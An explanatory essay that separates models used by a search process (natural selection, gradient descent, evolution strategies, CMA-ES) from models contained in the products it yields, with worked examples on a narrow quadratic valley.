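# Models in the search and models in what it produces: what calling evolution "model-free" does and does not mean

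## Two questions behind the word "model-free"

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population, depending on how well their bearers reproduce. Over enough generations, it produces eyes and wings without any foresight. In machine learning, a method is called model-free if it improves behaviour through trial and error, without an explicit description of how the environment works. Evolution seems to be a very clear example.

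Some of the animals that evolution produced, however, do work with a description of their environment. Researchers on animal learning distinguish a habit system, which relies on stored associations between situations or actions and their long-run value, from a goal-directed system, which uses an internal model to compare the outcomes of possible actions. *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* starts from this distinction. A process that tries variants and keeps what reproduces has therefore made creatures that predict and plan, which makes it ambiguous to call evolution "model-free". People may mean that the process that finds the designs uses no model, or that the designs it finds contain none, which is false for many animals.

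The *search*, or optimizer, is the process that generates, tests and changes candidates. Natural selection is one example. Another is gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. A third is an evolution strategy, which perturbs parameters at random and moves towards the versions that scored better. The *product* is what the search yields and what then acts in the world, such as an organism, a trained network or a thermostat. A search-level model is a model that the search uses to choose its next candidate or to judge candidates without trying them. A product-level model is inside the product and represents the environment, whatever process made the product.

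All four combinations exist:

| | The product contains no model | The product contains a model |
|---|---|---|
| **The search uses no model** | Natural selection produces the thorns of a hawthorn | Natural selection produces a rat that finds its way by an internal map |
| **The search uses a model** | A computer simulates the pressure on bottle caps and picks the best shape | A chess program looks ahead through the rules of chess while it learns, and again while it plays |

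The chess program is roughly AlphaZero. As OpenAI's *Kinds of RL Algorithms* (2018) explains, during training a planning procedure looks ahead from the moves suggested by the current policy (the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action) and finds a better move than the policy alone would have chosen. Training then shifts the policy towards that move. Natural selection, in the top row, is usually described as working without a model, though some people would say it has a model of sorts in the DNA of adapted organisms.

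The two answers may be related, even though there are examples of all four combinations. Some environments may push almost any search towards products that contain models. But inferring one answer from the other requires an argument about the particular search and environment.

### A factory of simple robots

The two levels are easier to tell apart in an example from an online forum than in rats or chess. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), johnswentworth asked whether a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a world model and a search process. In a comment, Alex Flint described a computer that builds and deploys robots. The robots follow simple policies, such as going to a place, collecting a resource and putting up a simple structure. They have no world model and do no planning. Each day the computer picks out the robots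 that collected the most the day before and deploys more like them.

Flint found it hard to point to a world model or a planning process in this factory. If they exist, they are spread across the computer, the robots and the world. Flint then changed the factory to make it faster. The robots now send back video, which the computer uses to train a predictor of how a given robot policy is likely to turn out. The computer then searches for policies with good predicted results before building anything. The model and the planning are now easy to identify, and they were added only to speed up the older process.

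Flint was interested in the computer, but the robots are just as instructive. Suppose the faster factory still turns out robots with the same kind of fixed routine. The search now uses a model, but the robots are as simple as they were on the first day. Someone who took apart one robot from each factory might find nothing to show which factory had the predictor. Now suppose instead that the slow factory stays as it was, but its robots get larger controllers with some memory, and the ones that happen to keep track of where the ore lies bring back more of it. Copying the best robots would then spread an internal map through the fleet, even though the computer has no model.

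### How the term moved from the algorithm to the agent

"Model-free" began as a description of algorithms. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state of its environment. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. Kaelbling (1996), in *Learning an Optimal Policy*, uses "model" for knowledge of these two functions. Without that knowledge, an algorithm can estimate the functions and work out a policy from them, or it can learn a policy directly from experience without estimating them, which makes it model-free. Kaelbling notes that control engineers make a parallel distinction between indirect and direct adaptive control.

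The standard example is Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe as "a form of model-free reinforcement learning" that spares agents the work of building maps. The agent notes its state x, takes an action a, observes the next state y and the reward r, and adjusts a single number, its estimate of how good a is in x:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(x, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(y, b)]

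The maximum runs over the actions b available in y. The learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. No term in the rule predicts y. The agent finds out where an action leads by taking it, and then keeps only the updated estimate.

Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the estimates are stored in a look-up table. A table with one number for each pair of state and action has no spare room for an unplanned map or planner to form, although an outsider might still deduce something about the environment from the numbers. When the algorithm produced only such a table, "the algorithm uses no model" and "the agent has no model" were nearly equivalent in practice, so writers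 had little need to specify which they meant.

Even among algorithms, the distinction between model-free and model-based was never sharp. The Dyna architectures in Sutton (1990), *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, alternate between trial and error in the world and planning on a learned model of it. Watkins and Dayan themselves saw a continuum. An agent that stores its past episodes can learn from them repeatedly. In the limit of endless replay, it learns the best actions for the sample of the world it has recorded, which are the actions a method with an estimated model would compute.

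Once neural networks replaced the tables, one of the two statements could be true without the other, but the vocabulary did not change to reflect this. OpenAI's teaching page introduces the distinction as one between algorithms, defines it by whether "the agent" has access to a model or learns one, and a few lines later applies the label to algorithms again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps to the older usage, in which "model-free" describes how an algorithm learns the policy. *World Models* (2026), a survey, draws the line by whether the agent learns an explicit model of the environment's dynamics or learns its behaviour directly from reward. The word "explicit" is important there because a network trained on reward alone may still form a model that no designer put in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) refers to growing evidence that "model-free agents" learn implicit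 world models. The phrase is contradictory if it describes the agents themselves, so it makes sense only as shorthand for agents produced by model-free training.

Neuroscientists extended the term to learning in animals. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts how researchers came to interpret the older distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour computationally, in terms of model-based and model-free learning. In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, "model-free" names a component of the brain that relies on stored estimates of future reward and adapts poorly when the animal's needs change, for instance when it is no longer hungry. This usage is reasonable, but it involves two searches: natural selection, which produced the component, and the component itself, which adjusts the animal's behaviour over a lifetime. Calling the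 component model-free describes the learning inside the animal and leaves open how evolution arrived at a brain that learns this way.

Behaviour doesn't reliably show whether a system is model-free either. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines the "two-step task", an experiment that researchers had offered as evidence of model-free control in humans. A model-based algorithm that combines actions into fixed sequences could produce the same habitual patterns.

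### What a model can be a model of

In the factory example, each robot might have two settings, leg length and walking speed, and a score equal to the weight of ore it brings home. The computer or a robot could have a model of at least three different things.

One is the fitness landscape, the function that gives each design its score. A model of the landscape predicts the weight of ore from a pair of settings. Engineers call such a model a surrogate, and use it in place of real trials because it costs less to run.

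A model of the distribution of good candidates records where the successful designs lie, but it need not predict any design's score. It might record, for example, that successful designs cluster around long legs and low speeds, and that the best speed falls as the legs get longer. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms fit a probability distribution to the better candidates and draw the next batch from it. Covariance adaptation gives some evolution strategies a similar model.

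In reinforcement learning, a world model is a model of the environment's dynamics. It describes what happens from one moment to the next, for example, that a robot crossing wet clay at a certain speed will slip.

A good model of the dynamics can stand in for a model of the landscape by simulating a robot's whole day and weighing the simulated ore, though this takes more computing time. A surrogate can't stand in for a model of the dynamics. Even if it correctly predicts forty kilograms for long-legged robots, that one figure combines the effects of the clay, the hills and the weather, which can't be recovered from it. By the distinctions here, the predictor in the faster factory, which Flint called a world model, is closer to a surrogate, because it predicts a result from a whole policy and need not represent any of the steps between.

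### What it takes to contain one

It is harder to say when a product *contains* a model. The most careful attempt at a definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* One of their illustrations is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera α turns the room into images, and a network f turns images into motor commands. Cut the network at some inner layer, so that f₁ takes images to the activations Z at that layer and f₂ takes the activations to commands. Let M be a simplified version of the room, a floor plan with the robot's position marked. The network contains M as a world model if there is a function g that reads M off the activations and agrees with φ₁, the mapping from the real room to the plan:

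φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both g and φ₁ must be simple. Often g is linear, and φ₁ is something a person could describe. Without that restriction, one could pick any g, define φ₁ to match it, and find a world model in every network.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. For example, statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some facts of geography, so finding a linear map of the world inside a language model is not enough to show that the network made it. A model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can compute it from the output either, which rules out models that the task more or less forced on the network.

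None of this shows that the network uses the model. The activations might split into two parts, one containing the floor plan and the other supplying everything that later computation depends on. Li and colleagues call a model *causal* if it accounts for some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held this neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron doesn't fully determine the next character, so the model is causal but incomplete. A *causally complete* model would determine the output entirely, which Li and colleagues think is possible for small networks on artificial tasks but unlikely for ChatGPT.

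Li and colleagues' definition covers only states. Under it, a network must represent the plan of the room and the robot's place in it, but need not represent where a left turn would take the robot. A model in reinforcement learning includes that information, because it consists of transitions and rewards. A network can therefore satisfy Li and colleagues' definition without containing a model in the reinforcement-learning sense. Conversely, they point out that the best-known networks built under the name "world models" do not necessarily contain a world model by their definition.

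For the rest of the argument it is enough to separate three grades of containing a model:

- **Recoverable.** An outsider can compute the model from the product's behaviour, values or activations, whether or not the product uses it.
- **Causally used.** Changing the model inside the product changes what the product does, in the way the model's content would lead one to expect.
- **Used for planning.** The product predicts and evaluates the consequences of actions before it acts, and chooses accordingly.

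*General agents contain world models* concerns recoverable models. Its method computes a model of the environment from an agent's policy and goal, without examining the agent's internals. Two agents with the same policy would yield the same model even if one were an enormous look-up table. Li and colleagues would not say that the table has a model. They note that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from stored move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. The two papers do not contradict each other as long as "model" is read in the sense each paper uses.

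A guided missile may track its target with a simple model and steer by a formula. The model has a causal effect on the steering, but the missile doesn't compare alternatives. Planning requires that comparison, so evidence of planning in networks produced by model-free training is rarer than evidence of causal use, though researchers have reported some in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

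Another of Flint's comments describes an awkward intermediate case. An agent might first form a world model and then plan with it, both by gradient descent. Flint proposed replacing this with a procedure that starts with any plan and repeatedly samples a number of possible world models, scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective, and nudges the plan according to each model in proportion to its score. Flint argued that this should converge to the same plan, though generally with more computation. The machine's memory never holds a world model that sums up what the agent believes, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent planned without models, because it used a new batch of them at every step.

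### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a different distinction between optimizers, one that people easily confuse with the distinction between search and product. A *selection* process can produce any candidate in its space, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice counts. Demski's typical example is simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm. A *control* process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, repeatedly senses and steers. Each decision affects what it can do next, and it can't go back to try other paths.

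Demski was responding to a paper on optimizers that arise inside trained systems, in which only systems that search internally through options and score them against an explicit objective count as "optimizers". This definition rightly excludes a bottle cap, but it also excludes much that lies between a bottle cap and a chess program. A thermostat corrects deviations without comparing options, and a plant is something like a very complicated thermostat. The missile may have a world model and still do no searching. The chess program is a controller, because each move in a real game counts, and it controls by selection, because it examines many possible moves before making one.

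Selection and control therefore appear at both levels. Products are mostly controllers, and some contain selection processes. Searches are mostly selection processes, but an efficient search also needs some control, because each trial uses resources and the next one has to be chosen. Demski observes that a search can do this using a model of its own fitness landscape, and can even plan its next trial by searching within that model. His example of real methods that model the landscape is estimation-of-distribution algorithms, though strictly they fit the distribution of good candidates. Planning trials is worthwhile only when each one uses enough resources.

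Natural selection fits the scheme imperfectly. Demski counts it as a selection process but grants that it runs like an online algorithm, with no separate testing phase before the results matter. Demski also suspects that the distinction may apply more to ways of analysing a system than to the systems themselves.

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, adds that an outer optimizer and the inner one it produces can differ in type. Reinforcement learning, which Wentworth classes as control, can produce an agent that selects among plans inside a model. A person selecting among designs can produce a controller, such as a thermostat. The thermostat may have no world model, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of its internal variables correspond to the ones its designer had in mind.

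## What gradient descent and evolution strategies know about the fitness landscape

A search may have no model of the environment and still gather a lot of information about the fitness landscape. How much it gathers varies widely between algorithms, and a small problem with two parameters is enough to show the differences. The task is to minimise

f(x, y) = x² + 100y²

Lower scores are better here, and the best point is x = 0, y = 0. The landscape is a long, narrow valley. Its floor runs along x, and its walls rise so steeply along y that an error of 0.1 in y raises the score as much as an error of 1 in x. A search method can obtain the value of f at any point it tries, and some methods can also obtain the slope there, but none has access to the formula.

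### Random draws and blind mutations

Random search draws points from a fixed region and keeps the best one so far, which has no influence on the next draw. Suppose the region is the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and the goal is a cost below 0.0001, which is the cost at x = 0.01 on the valley floor. The points that meet this goal fill an ellipse covering about one part in 127,000 of the square, so random search needs about 127,000 draws on average. Getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many draws with two parameters, and ten billion times as many with ten.

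Mutation and selection also store one point, but they generate each new candidate from it by adding a random Gaussian step. The candidate replaces the current point if its cost is lower. This works well until the fixed step size is too large. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one mutation in 2,000 lowers the cost once the search has reached x = 0.01 on the valley floor, because nearly every step overshoots the small ellipse of better points. At x = 0.001, the figure is one in 200,000.

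The classic remedy is the one-fifth rule. The search multiplies its step size by some factor c after each success and divides it by the fourth root of c after each failure, so the size holds steady when one mutation in five succeeds. The search now stores a crude estimate of how far it can usually jump from its current point on the landscape before fitness falls.

One number is not enough to search a narrow valley quickly, though. As Glasmachers and Krause (2020) recount in *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy*, Jägersküpper proved that this simple method approaches the bottom of any quadratic bowl at a steady proportional rate, but that the running time grows linearly with the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 in the example. Round mutations have to be small enough for the steep direction, so progress along the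 shallow one is slow. The number of steep directions also matters. In *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022), the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest curvature divided by the sum of all the curvatures. With ten parameters and a condition number of 100, the guarantee is about eight times worse for nine steep directions and one shallow one than for one steep direction and nine shallow ones.

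### Slope and curvature

Gradient descent obtains the slope ∇f at the current point θ and takes a step against it, θ ← θ − η∇f(θ). The slope of the example is (2x, 200y), so the two parameters change independently:

x ← (1 − 2η) · x  
y ← (1 − 200η) · y

With η = 0.005, the first step sets y to zero, but x shrinks by only 1% per step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 460 steps. The best fixed η, just below 0.01, still needs about 230. Above 0.01, y flips sign and grows at every step.

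Each step of gradient descent relies on a linear approximation, f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · Δ. This is a search-level model of the landscape because it predicts the value of f at points the search has not tried. The model is very limited, however. It is accurate only near θ, and gradient descent discards it after every step, keeping only the new point.

Newton's method also uses curvature, which it gets from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. It approximates f by a quadratic and jumps to the lowest point of that quadratic by taking the step −H⁻¹∇f. In the example, H has 2 and 200 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the step is (−x, −y) and the search reaches the minimum in one step.

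On a landscape that is not quadratic, the same jump can land at a much worse point. Trust-region methods therefore minimise the quadratic only within some distance of the current point, then try the result and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. They widen the region if the prediction was good and shrink it if it was bad. Michael Powell developed versions that need no derivatives. One of them, BOBYQA, keeps a set of points it has tried and fits a quadratic through their objective values, changing its previous estimate of the Hessian as little as possible. As Glasmachers and Krause note, (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 points are enough to learn the exact Hessian of a quadratic with n parameters. For the valley, the method could predict the objective value of every other point after six well-placed trials, and the seventh trial could be the minimum.

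### A slope from scores alone

Evolution strategies usually have to manage with scores. In one common form, the search stores a parameter vector θ and a width σ. It draws random vectors ε from a standard normal distribution, scores the points θ + σε, and averages:

g = (1/σ) · E[f(θ + σε) ε]

The evolution strategy then moves θ slightly against g. Perturbations with higher loss have more weight in the average, so θ moves away from them.

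The vector g is the exact slope of a smoothed objective, f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)], which is the average cost in a cloud of width σ around θ. This average is an integral over the sampled points z = θ + σε, where θ appears only in the probability density of z and not in f(z). Differentiating the density with respect to θ multiplies it by (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ, and this gives the formula for g. The derivation never differentiates f, so the method works even if f has jumps or flat steps.

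For the valley, the smoothed objective is x² + 100y² + 101σ². Smoothing only adds a constant, so an evolution strategy with enough samples follows the same path as gradient descent and takes the same 460 steps. On a bumpy landscape the two methods behave differently. The Rastrigin function, a standard test problem, is a bowl with a ripple of height 10 in each coordinate. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 reduces the ripple to about 0.07, which leaves a single minimum. With σ = 0.01 the ripple loses only 0.2% of its height, and every local dip remains in the objective being searched.

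Evolution strategies need many trials to estimate the gradient. Each pair of opposite perturbations, θ + σε and θ − σε, measures the slope along one random direction, and a network with a million parameters has a million independent directions. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, finds the slope along all of them with about as much computation as a few evaluations.

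Many evolution strategies use only the order of the scores, not their values. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima by coupling with quadratic models*, analyses one that stores a mean and a step size. It draws a batch of candidates around the mean, sorts them, and moves the mean along a weighted average of the best candidates' steps. If that average is longer than a random choice of candidates would produce, the best steps were pointing the same way, and the step size grows. Otherwise it shrinks. Replacing f by any increasing function of f, such as its exponential, would leave the run unchanged, because the search uses only which of two points is lower, not how much lower it is.

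Gissler proved that if this strategy starts close enough to a local minimum with small enough steps, it very probably converges to that minimum at a constant proportional rate, even if the landscape has other minima. This is the same rate it would have on the quadratic that matches f at the minimum. The proof uses that quadratic as a model of the landscape, but the algorithm does not. With ten parameters, the algorithm stores eleven numbers, none of which is a curvature.

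### How mutations absorb the curvature

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also stores the shape of its mutation distribution. It draws candidates from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance σ²C, where the matrix C describes how far mutations spread in each direction, relative to the others, and how they vary together. The ideal C is proportional to the inverse Hessian. In the example, H⁻¹ has 1/2 and 1/200 on its diagonal, so mutations should have a hundred times the variance in x that they have in y, or ten times the standard deviation.

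Such mutations are scaled to the valley's curvature. Measured in units of these mutations, the valley is a round bowl, because with v = 10y the cost becomes x² + v². Glasmachers and Krause (2020) explain in *The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* that once C has adapted, every quadratic bowl is as easy as a round one, so the search's speed no longer depends on the condition number.

CMA-ES finds this shape by shifting C towards the steps that succeeded. In simplified form, the update is

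C ← (1 − c) · C + c · Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

where yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, in units of σ, wᵢ is its weight, and c is a learning rate. In the valley, candidates that stray far in y lose. The successful steps are longer in x, and C stretches accordingly.

The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy measures the curvature more directly. It scores the mean m and two opposite points, m + v and m − v, and computes

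[f(m + v) + f(m − v) − 2f(m)] / |v|²

In the valley, this gives 2 along x and 200 along y, wherever m is. One full update then widens initially round mutations by a factor of 3.16 in x and narrows them by the same factor in y, which produces exactly the ten-to-one shape. But the directions are random, and some are less informative. If the two directions were the diagonals, both measurements would be 101 and the update would change nothing.

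Glasmachers and Krause proved for a minimal version of their strategy that C approaches a multiple of the inverse Hessian and never moves further away from it. *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy* (2025) describes this version as the first evolution strategy for which anyone had thoroughly proved the benefit of covariance adaptation. CMA-ES had been in use for more than 20 years when Gissler's thesis, *Linear convergence of evolution strategies with covariance matrix adaptation* (2024), proved that it converges at a steady rate on functions whose contours are ellipsoids, and that its covariance approximates the inverse Hessian of a convex quadratic.

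### Why the winners trace the valley

Covariance adaptation can work because the successful samples already have the shape of the valley, even if the search does nothing with it. Shir and Yehudayoff (2018), in *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies*, proved this for a sampler that never moves and never adapts. In each round it draws λ candidates with round Gaussian mutations about a fixed point and records only the best one. After many rounds, one computes the covariance matrix C of the recorded winners. If f is a quadratic bowl, there is a number α, which depends on H and λ, such that

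αCH → I as λ → ∞

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, C becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian. The fixed point can be anywhere on the bowl.

The proof starts from the fact that when λ is huge, a candidate has to be extremely close to the minimum to win. Within such a small region, the mutations are almost equally dense everywhere, so a candidate's chance of winning depends only on its cost. Points of equal cost lie on an ellipse, which in the example is ten times longer in x than in y, so the winners also spread ten times farther in x. If the sampler sits at the minimum and draws 1,000 candidates per round with mutations of width 1, the winners spread about 0.1 in x and 0.01 in y.

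The result holds only under strict conditions, which are an exactly quadratic objective, round mutations about a point that does not move, one winner per round, and a population that tends to infinity. Even then, it holds only up to the unknown factor α. Shir and Yehudayoff call the population sizes impractical. In their simulations, with up to 100,000 candidates per round, the match improved as the population grew, but more slowly with more parameters, further from the minimum, or in more elongated valleys. They found the same pattern when they recorded the second-best or fifth-best candidate instead of the best, but they did not prove it.

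Part of the result does not require a large population. In *On the Theoretical Capacity of Evolution Strategies to Statistically Learn the Landscape Hessian*, Shir, Roslund and Yehudayoff (2016) had already shown that when the sampler is centered at the minimum, the axes of C line up with those of the valley for any population size λ. They also point out that selection uses only the ranking of the candidates' objective values, not their positions.

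In the terms of the previous section, the covariance in these theorems is a recoverable model of the landscape. Anyone with the list of winners can compute the valley's shape, but the sampler doesn't use this information, and its mutations remain isotropic throughout the search. CMA-ES computes a similar statistic and uses it to draw its next candidates, so its model has a causal effect on the search.

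### Keeping only a distribution

The estimation-of-distribution algorithms in the previous section keep essentially only one thing between batches, the distribution they fitted to the better candidates. If the candidates are strings of bits, the simplest version stores the probability of a 1 at each position. When 70% of the selected strings have a 1 in the third position, about 70% of the next batch will too. More elaborate versions also record which bits tend to occur together.

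For numerical parameters, the distribution can be a Gaussian, which makes the method look much like CMA-ES. But the method measures spread from the mean of the selected points, while CMA-ES measures it from the old mean, and this small difference has large effects. Suppose the landscape is an endless uniform slope and the algorithm keeps the better half of each batch. The selected points lie on average 0.8 standard deviations downhill from the old mean. Measured from their own mean, their spread along the slope is only 60% of the old spread, so each move is shorter than the last. All the moves together add up to about two of the original standard deviations, and the search comes to a halt. Measured from the old mean, as in CMA-ES, the spread doesn't shrink at all.

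The searches also differ in how much they have to store. Leaving aside scores and a few running averages, they keep the following between steps:

| Search | What it keeps | Numbers, 2 parameters | Numbers, 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Best point so far | 2 | 1 million |
| Gradient descent | Current point | 2 | 1 million |
| Newton's method | Current point | 2 | 1 million |
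| Evolution strategy with adaptive step size | Mean, step size | 3 | 1 million |
| Gaussian estimation of distribution | Mean, covariance | 5 | About 500 billion |
| CMA-ES | Mean, step size, covariance | 6 | About 500 billion |

Newton's method uses the full curvature but stores no more between steps than random search does, because it recomputes the Hessian at every step. A search can therefore use more information than it stores. The last two rows also show why a full covariance matrix is infeasible for a large neural network.

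### Two meanings of "model-based" in optimization

Researchers in optimization don't agree on which of these methods to call "model-based". Zlochin and Dorigo (2002) introduced "model-based search" as a common framework for estimation-of-distribution algorithms and several relatives, including ant colony optimization and the cross-entropy method. Dorigo, Zlochin and colleagues (2004) developed it in a longer article. In this framework, a model is a probability distribution over candidates. Instance-based search, by contrast, builds new candidates directly from old ones, as a genetic algorithm does when it recombines two parents. Hu, Wang and colleagues also use "model-based" in this sense in *A Survey of Some Model-Based Methods for Global Optimization*, which covers methods that use probability models to guide the construction of new candidates.

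Other authors use "model-based" for methods that model the objective. *Model-based Methods for Continuous and Discrete Global Optimization* applies the term to surrogates, and Gissler uses it for Powell's methods and lists evolution strategies separately. The documentation of Hyperactive, a software library, combines both meanings. Under *Sequential Model-Based Methods*, it defines these methods as building a model of the objective, which fits Bayesian optimization, but it also includes one that models the distributions of good and bad parameters. *A new Taxonomy of Global Optimization Algorithms* (Stork, Eiben and Bartz-Beielstein, 2018) uses "surrogate-based" for methods with an explicit model of the objective and "model-based" more generally, to include methods with statistical models that generate candidates.

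A quadratic fitted to the valley predicts an objective value at points the search has not tried, such as 25.25 at x = 0.5, y = 0.5. A distribution fitted to good candidates gives only a probability density there. A low density may mean that the point is bad or only that the search has never been near it. Hyperactive's grouping does have some logic, because a method that models good and bad candidates separately can rank untried points by comparing the two densities, which isn't possible with a single distribution of good candidates.

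### The slope of the loss and the environment

All of these models are about designs and their scores, and none is a model of the environment. The slope of a loss gives the change in score for a small change in a parameter, but the state of the ground cannot be recovered from that slope, or from the weight of ore in the robot factory.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how little gradient descent needs to know about the environment. Suppose a policy π with parameters θ gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and T gives the probabilities of the next state, as before. The probability of a whole sequence τ of states and actions is

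P(τ) = p(s₀) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The parameters θ appear only in the terms for π, so differentiating with respect to θ removes every term that contains T:

∇ log P(τ) = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

If R(τ) is the total reward of a sequence τ, the gradient of the expected reward is E[R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]. The agent can estimate it by acting, adding up its rewards and differentiating its own policy. The environment determines which sequences occur, but the algorithm doesn't need a description of the environment. The derivation resembles the one for evolution strategies, which differentiates the density of the samples but not the fitness function f.

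Gradient descent needs a detailed description of the network it produces, because backpropagation uses the derivative of every operation inside it. An evolution strategy can treat the network as a black box. So the extra information gradient descent has is mostly about the network.

The exception is a gradient taken through a differentiable simulator, a program that models the environment with equations that can be differentiated. Suppose a robot that walks at speed v over clay covers a distance v − kv² in an hour, where k measures how much it slips. A simulator that contains this equation gives the slope 1 − 2kv, which is 0.6 for k = 0.1 and v = 2. Two real trials, at speeds of 1.9 and 2.1, would also give 0.6. But to build the simulator, someone had to know how clay makes robots slip, and the search uses that knowledge to choose its next candidate. The trials provide only the slope, which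 would be the same on a dry hill that slows the robot by 40%. The simulator therefore puts a world model into the search, though the search may still produce a robot with one fixed speed.

### How far gradient descent resembles selection

Gradient descent and selection have a good deal of mathematics in common. Frank (2025) sets it out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Take a population in which variant i has frequency qᵢ, trait value θᵢ and relative fitness wᵢ, where the average fitness is 1. After selection, its frequency is qᵢwᵢ. If the traits themselves stay the same, the mean trait changes by

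Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ = Cov(w, θ) = Var(θ) · s

where s is the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. With several traits, the change is M · s, where M is the covariance matrix of the traits and s is a vector of slopes.

Gradient descent has the same form, except that M is the step size η times the identity matrix. In Newton's method M is the inverse Hessian, and in CMA-ES it is approximately the adapted covariance. Frank adds one term for momentum and similar effects and another for noise, so that the form also covers most other learning algorithms. In the valley, a population with equal variance in x and y moves in the same direction as gradient descent, while one with a hundred times more variance in x than in y moves straight toward the minimum.

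Frank says that this law is not an empirical hypothesis. It divides any change into named parts, so two processes can both fit it without working by the same mechanism. The processes differ in where M and s come from. A programmer chooses η, but a population has whatever variation it happens to have. If every member has the same x, selection can't change x, however steep the slope. Selection also reduces its own variance, because the better variants spread and make the population more uniform, whereas gradient steps don't reduce η. CMA-ES was designed to prevent this collapse in variance.

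Gradient descent uses the slope at a single point, while selection uses a slope averaged over the whole population. If the score is the number of tests a program passes, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't start, but a population can still contain a variant that passes one more test. A mutant can also land on the far side of a ridge that gradient descent would never cross.

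The online post *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* counts gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside the evolution of antibiotic resistance in bacteria. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition, and mentioned work in which evolution strategies and gradient descent behaved differently in training a language model. Another replied that both processes work locally, with little or no foresight, and that gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the possible small steps.

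The reply is right about foresight, since neither process accounts for anything beyond the next step. But gradient descent doesn't try any of the small steps it "chooses among". It computes the best one from a linear approximation of the landscape, whereas selection has to produce variants and let them succeed or fail. Gradient descent therefore uses a model of the landscape, though a tiny one, where selection uses trials.

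### What a search without a model still assumes

Even a search with no explicit model can succeed only on certain landscapes. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, makes this precise. It applies to a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Any two searches that never repeat a candidate perform equally well on average, whatever rule they use to pick the next one, if the average covers every possible way of assigning scores to candidates and weights each equally.

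A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible landscapes. Suppose a search tries A and finds that it scores 1. B scores 1 in two of the four remaining landscapes, and so does C. The result at A gives no reason to prefer either, so a rule such as "stay close to what worked" has no advantage over its opposite.

We can spoil the valley in the same way by laying a fine grid over the square and shuffling the costs at random among the grid points. Random search still needs about as many draws as before, because it never used the points' locations. Mutation and selection lose all their advantage, because a point next to a good one is now no more likely to be good than any other. Their success on the original valley depended on the assumption that nearby points have similar costs, which is built into the rule of making small changes to whatever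 did best.

More elaborate searches assume more about the landscape. Gradient descent with η = 0.005 is stable only where the curvature stays below 400, so whoever picks that step size is making a guess about the curvature. CMA-ES relies on the valley keeping much the same shape as in the last few generations. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm that stores a separate probability for each bit works best if the bits contribute to the score independently. Stork and colleagues quote a principle from Törn and Žilinskas that an algorithm using all the information available in advance will outperform one that uses less. The theorem adds the condition that the information must be true of the landscape at hand.

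The theorem shows that when a search beats random draws, its rule suits the landscape, and that this fit needs an explanation. It doesn't show that all searches are equally good in practice, because almost all of the landscapes in its average are patternless, like the shuffled valley, and few real problems are.

An assumption of this kind differs from a model because the search never updates it and can't use it to predict the objective's value at a particular point. The assumption about the valley's shape may even be in the choice of units rather than in the algorithm. If someone had measured y in units a tenth of the size, the valley would have been a round bowl, and plain gradient descent with a step of 0.5 would have reached the bottom in one step, with no change to the algorithm.

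## Whether natural selection has a model of the environment

Natural selection has no programmer to choose a step size or the units of parameters, as gradient descent does. On the standard view it has no search-level model either, because mutations do not arise in response to need and variants are not evaluated in advance. Colder winters do not make a mutation for thicker fur more likely to occur in hares, and a hare with that mutation is tested only by whether it survives actual winters and leaves offspring.

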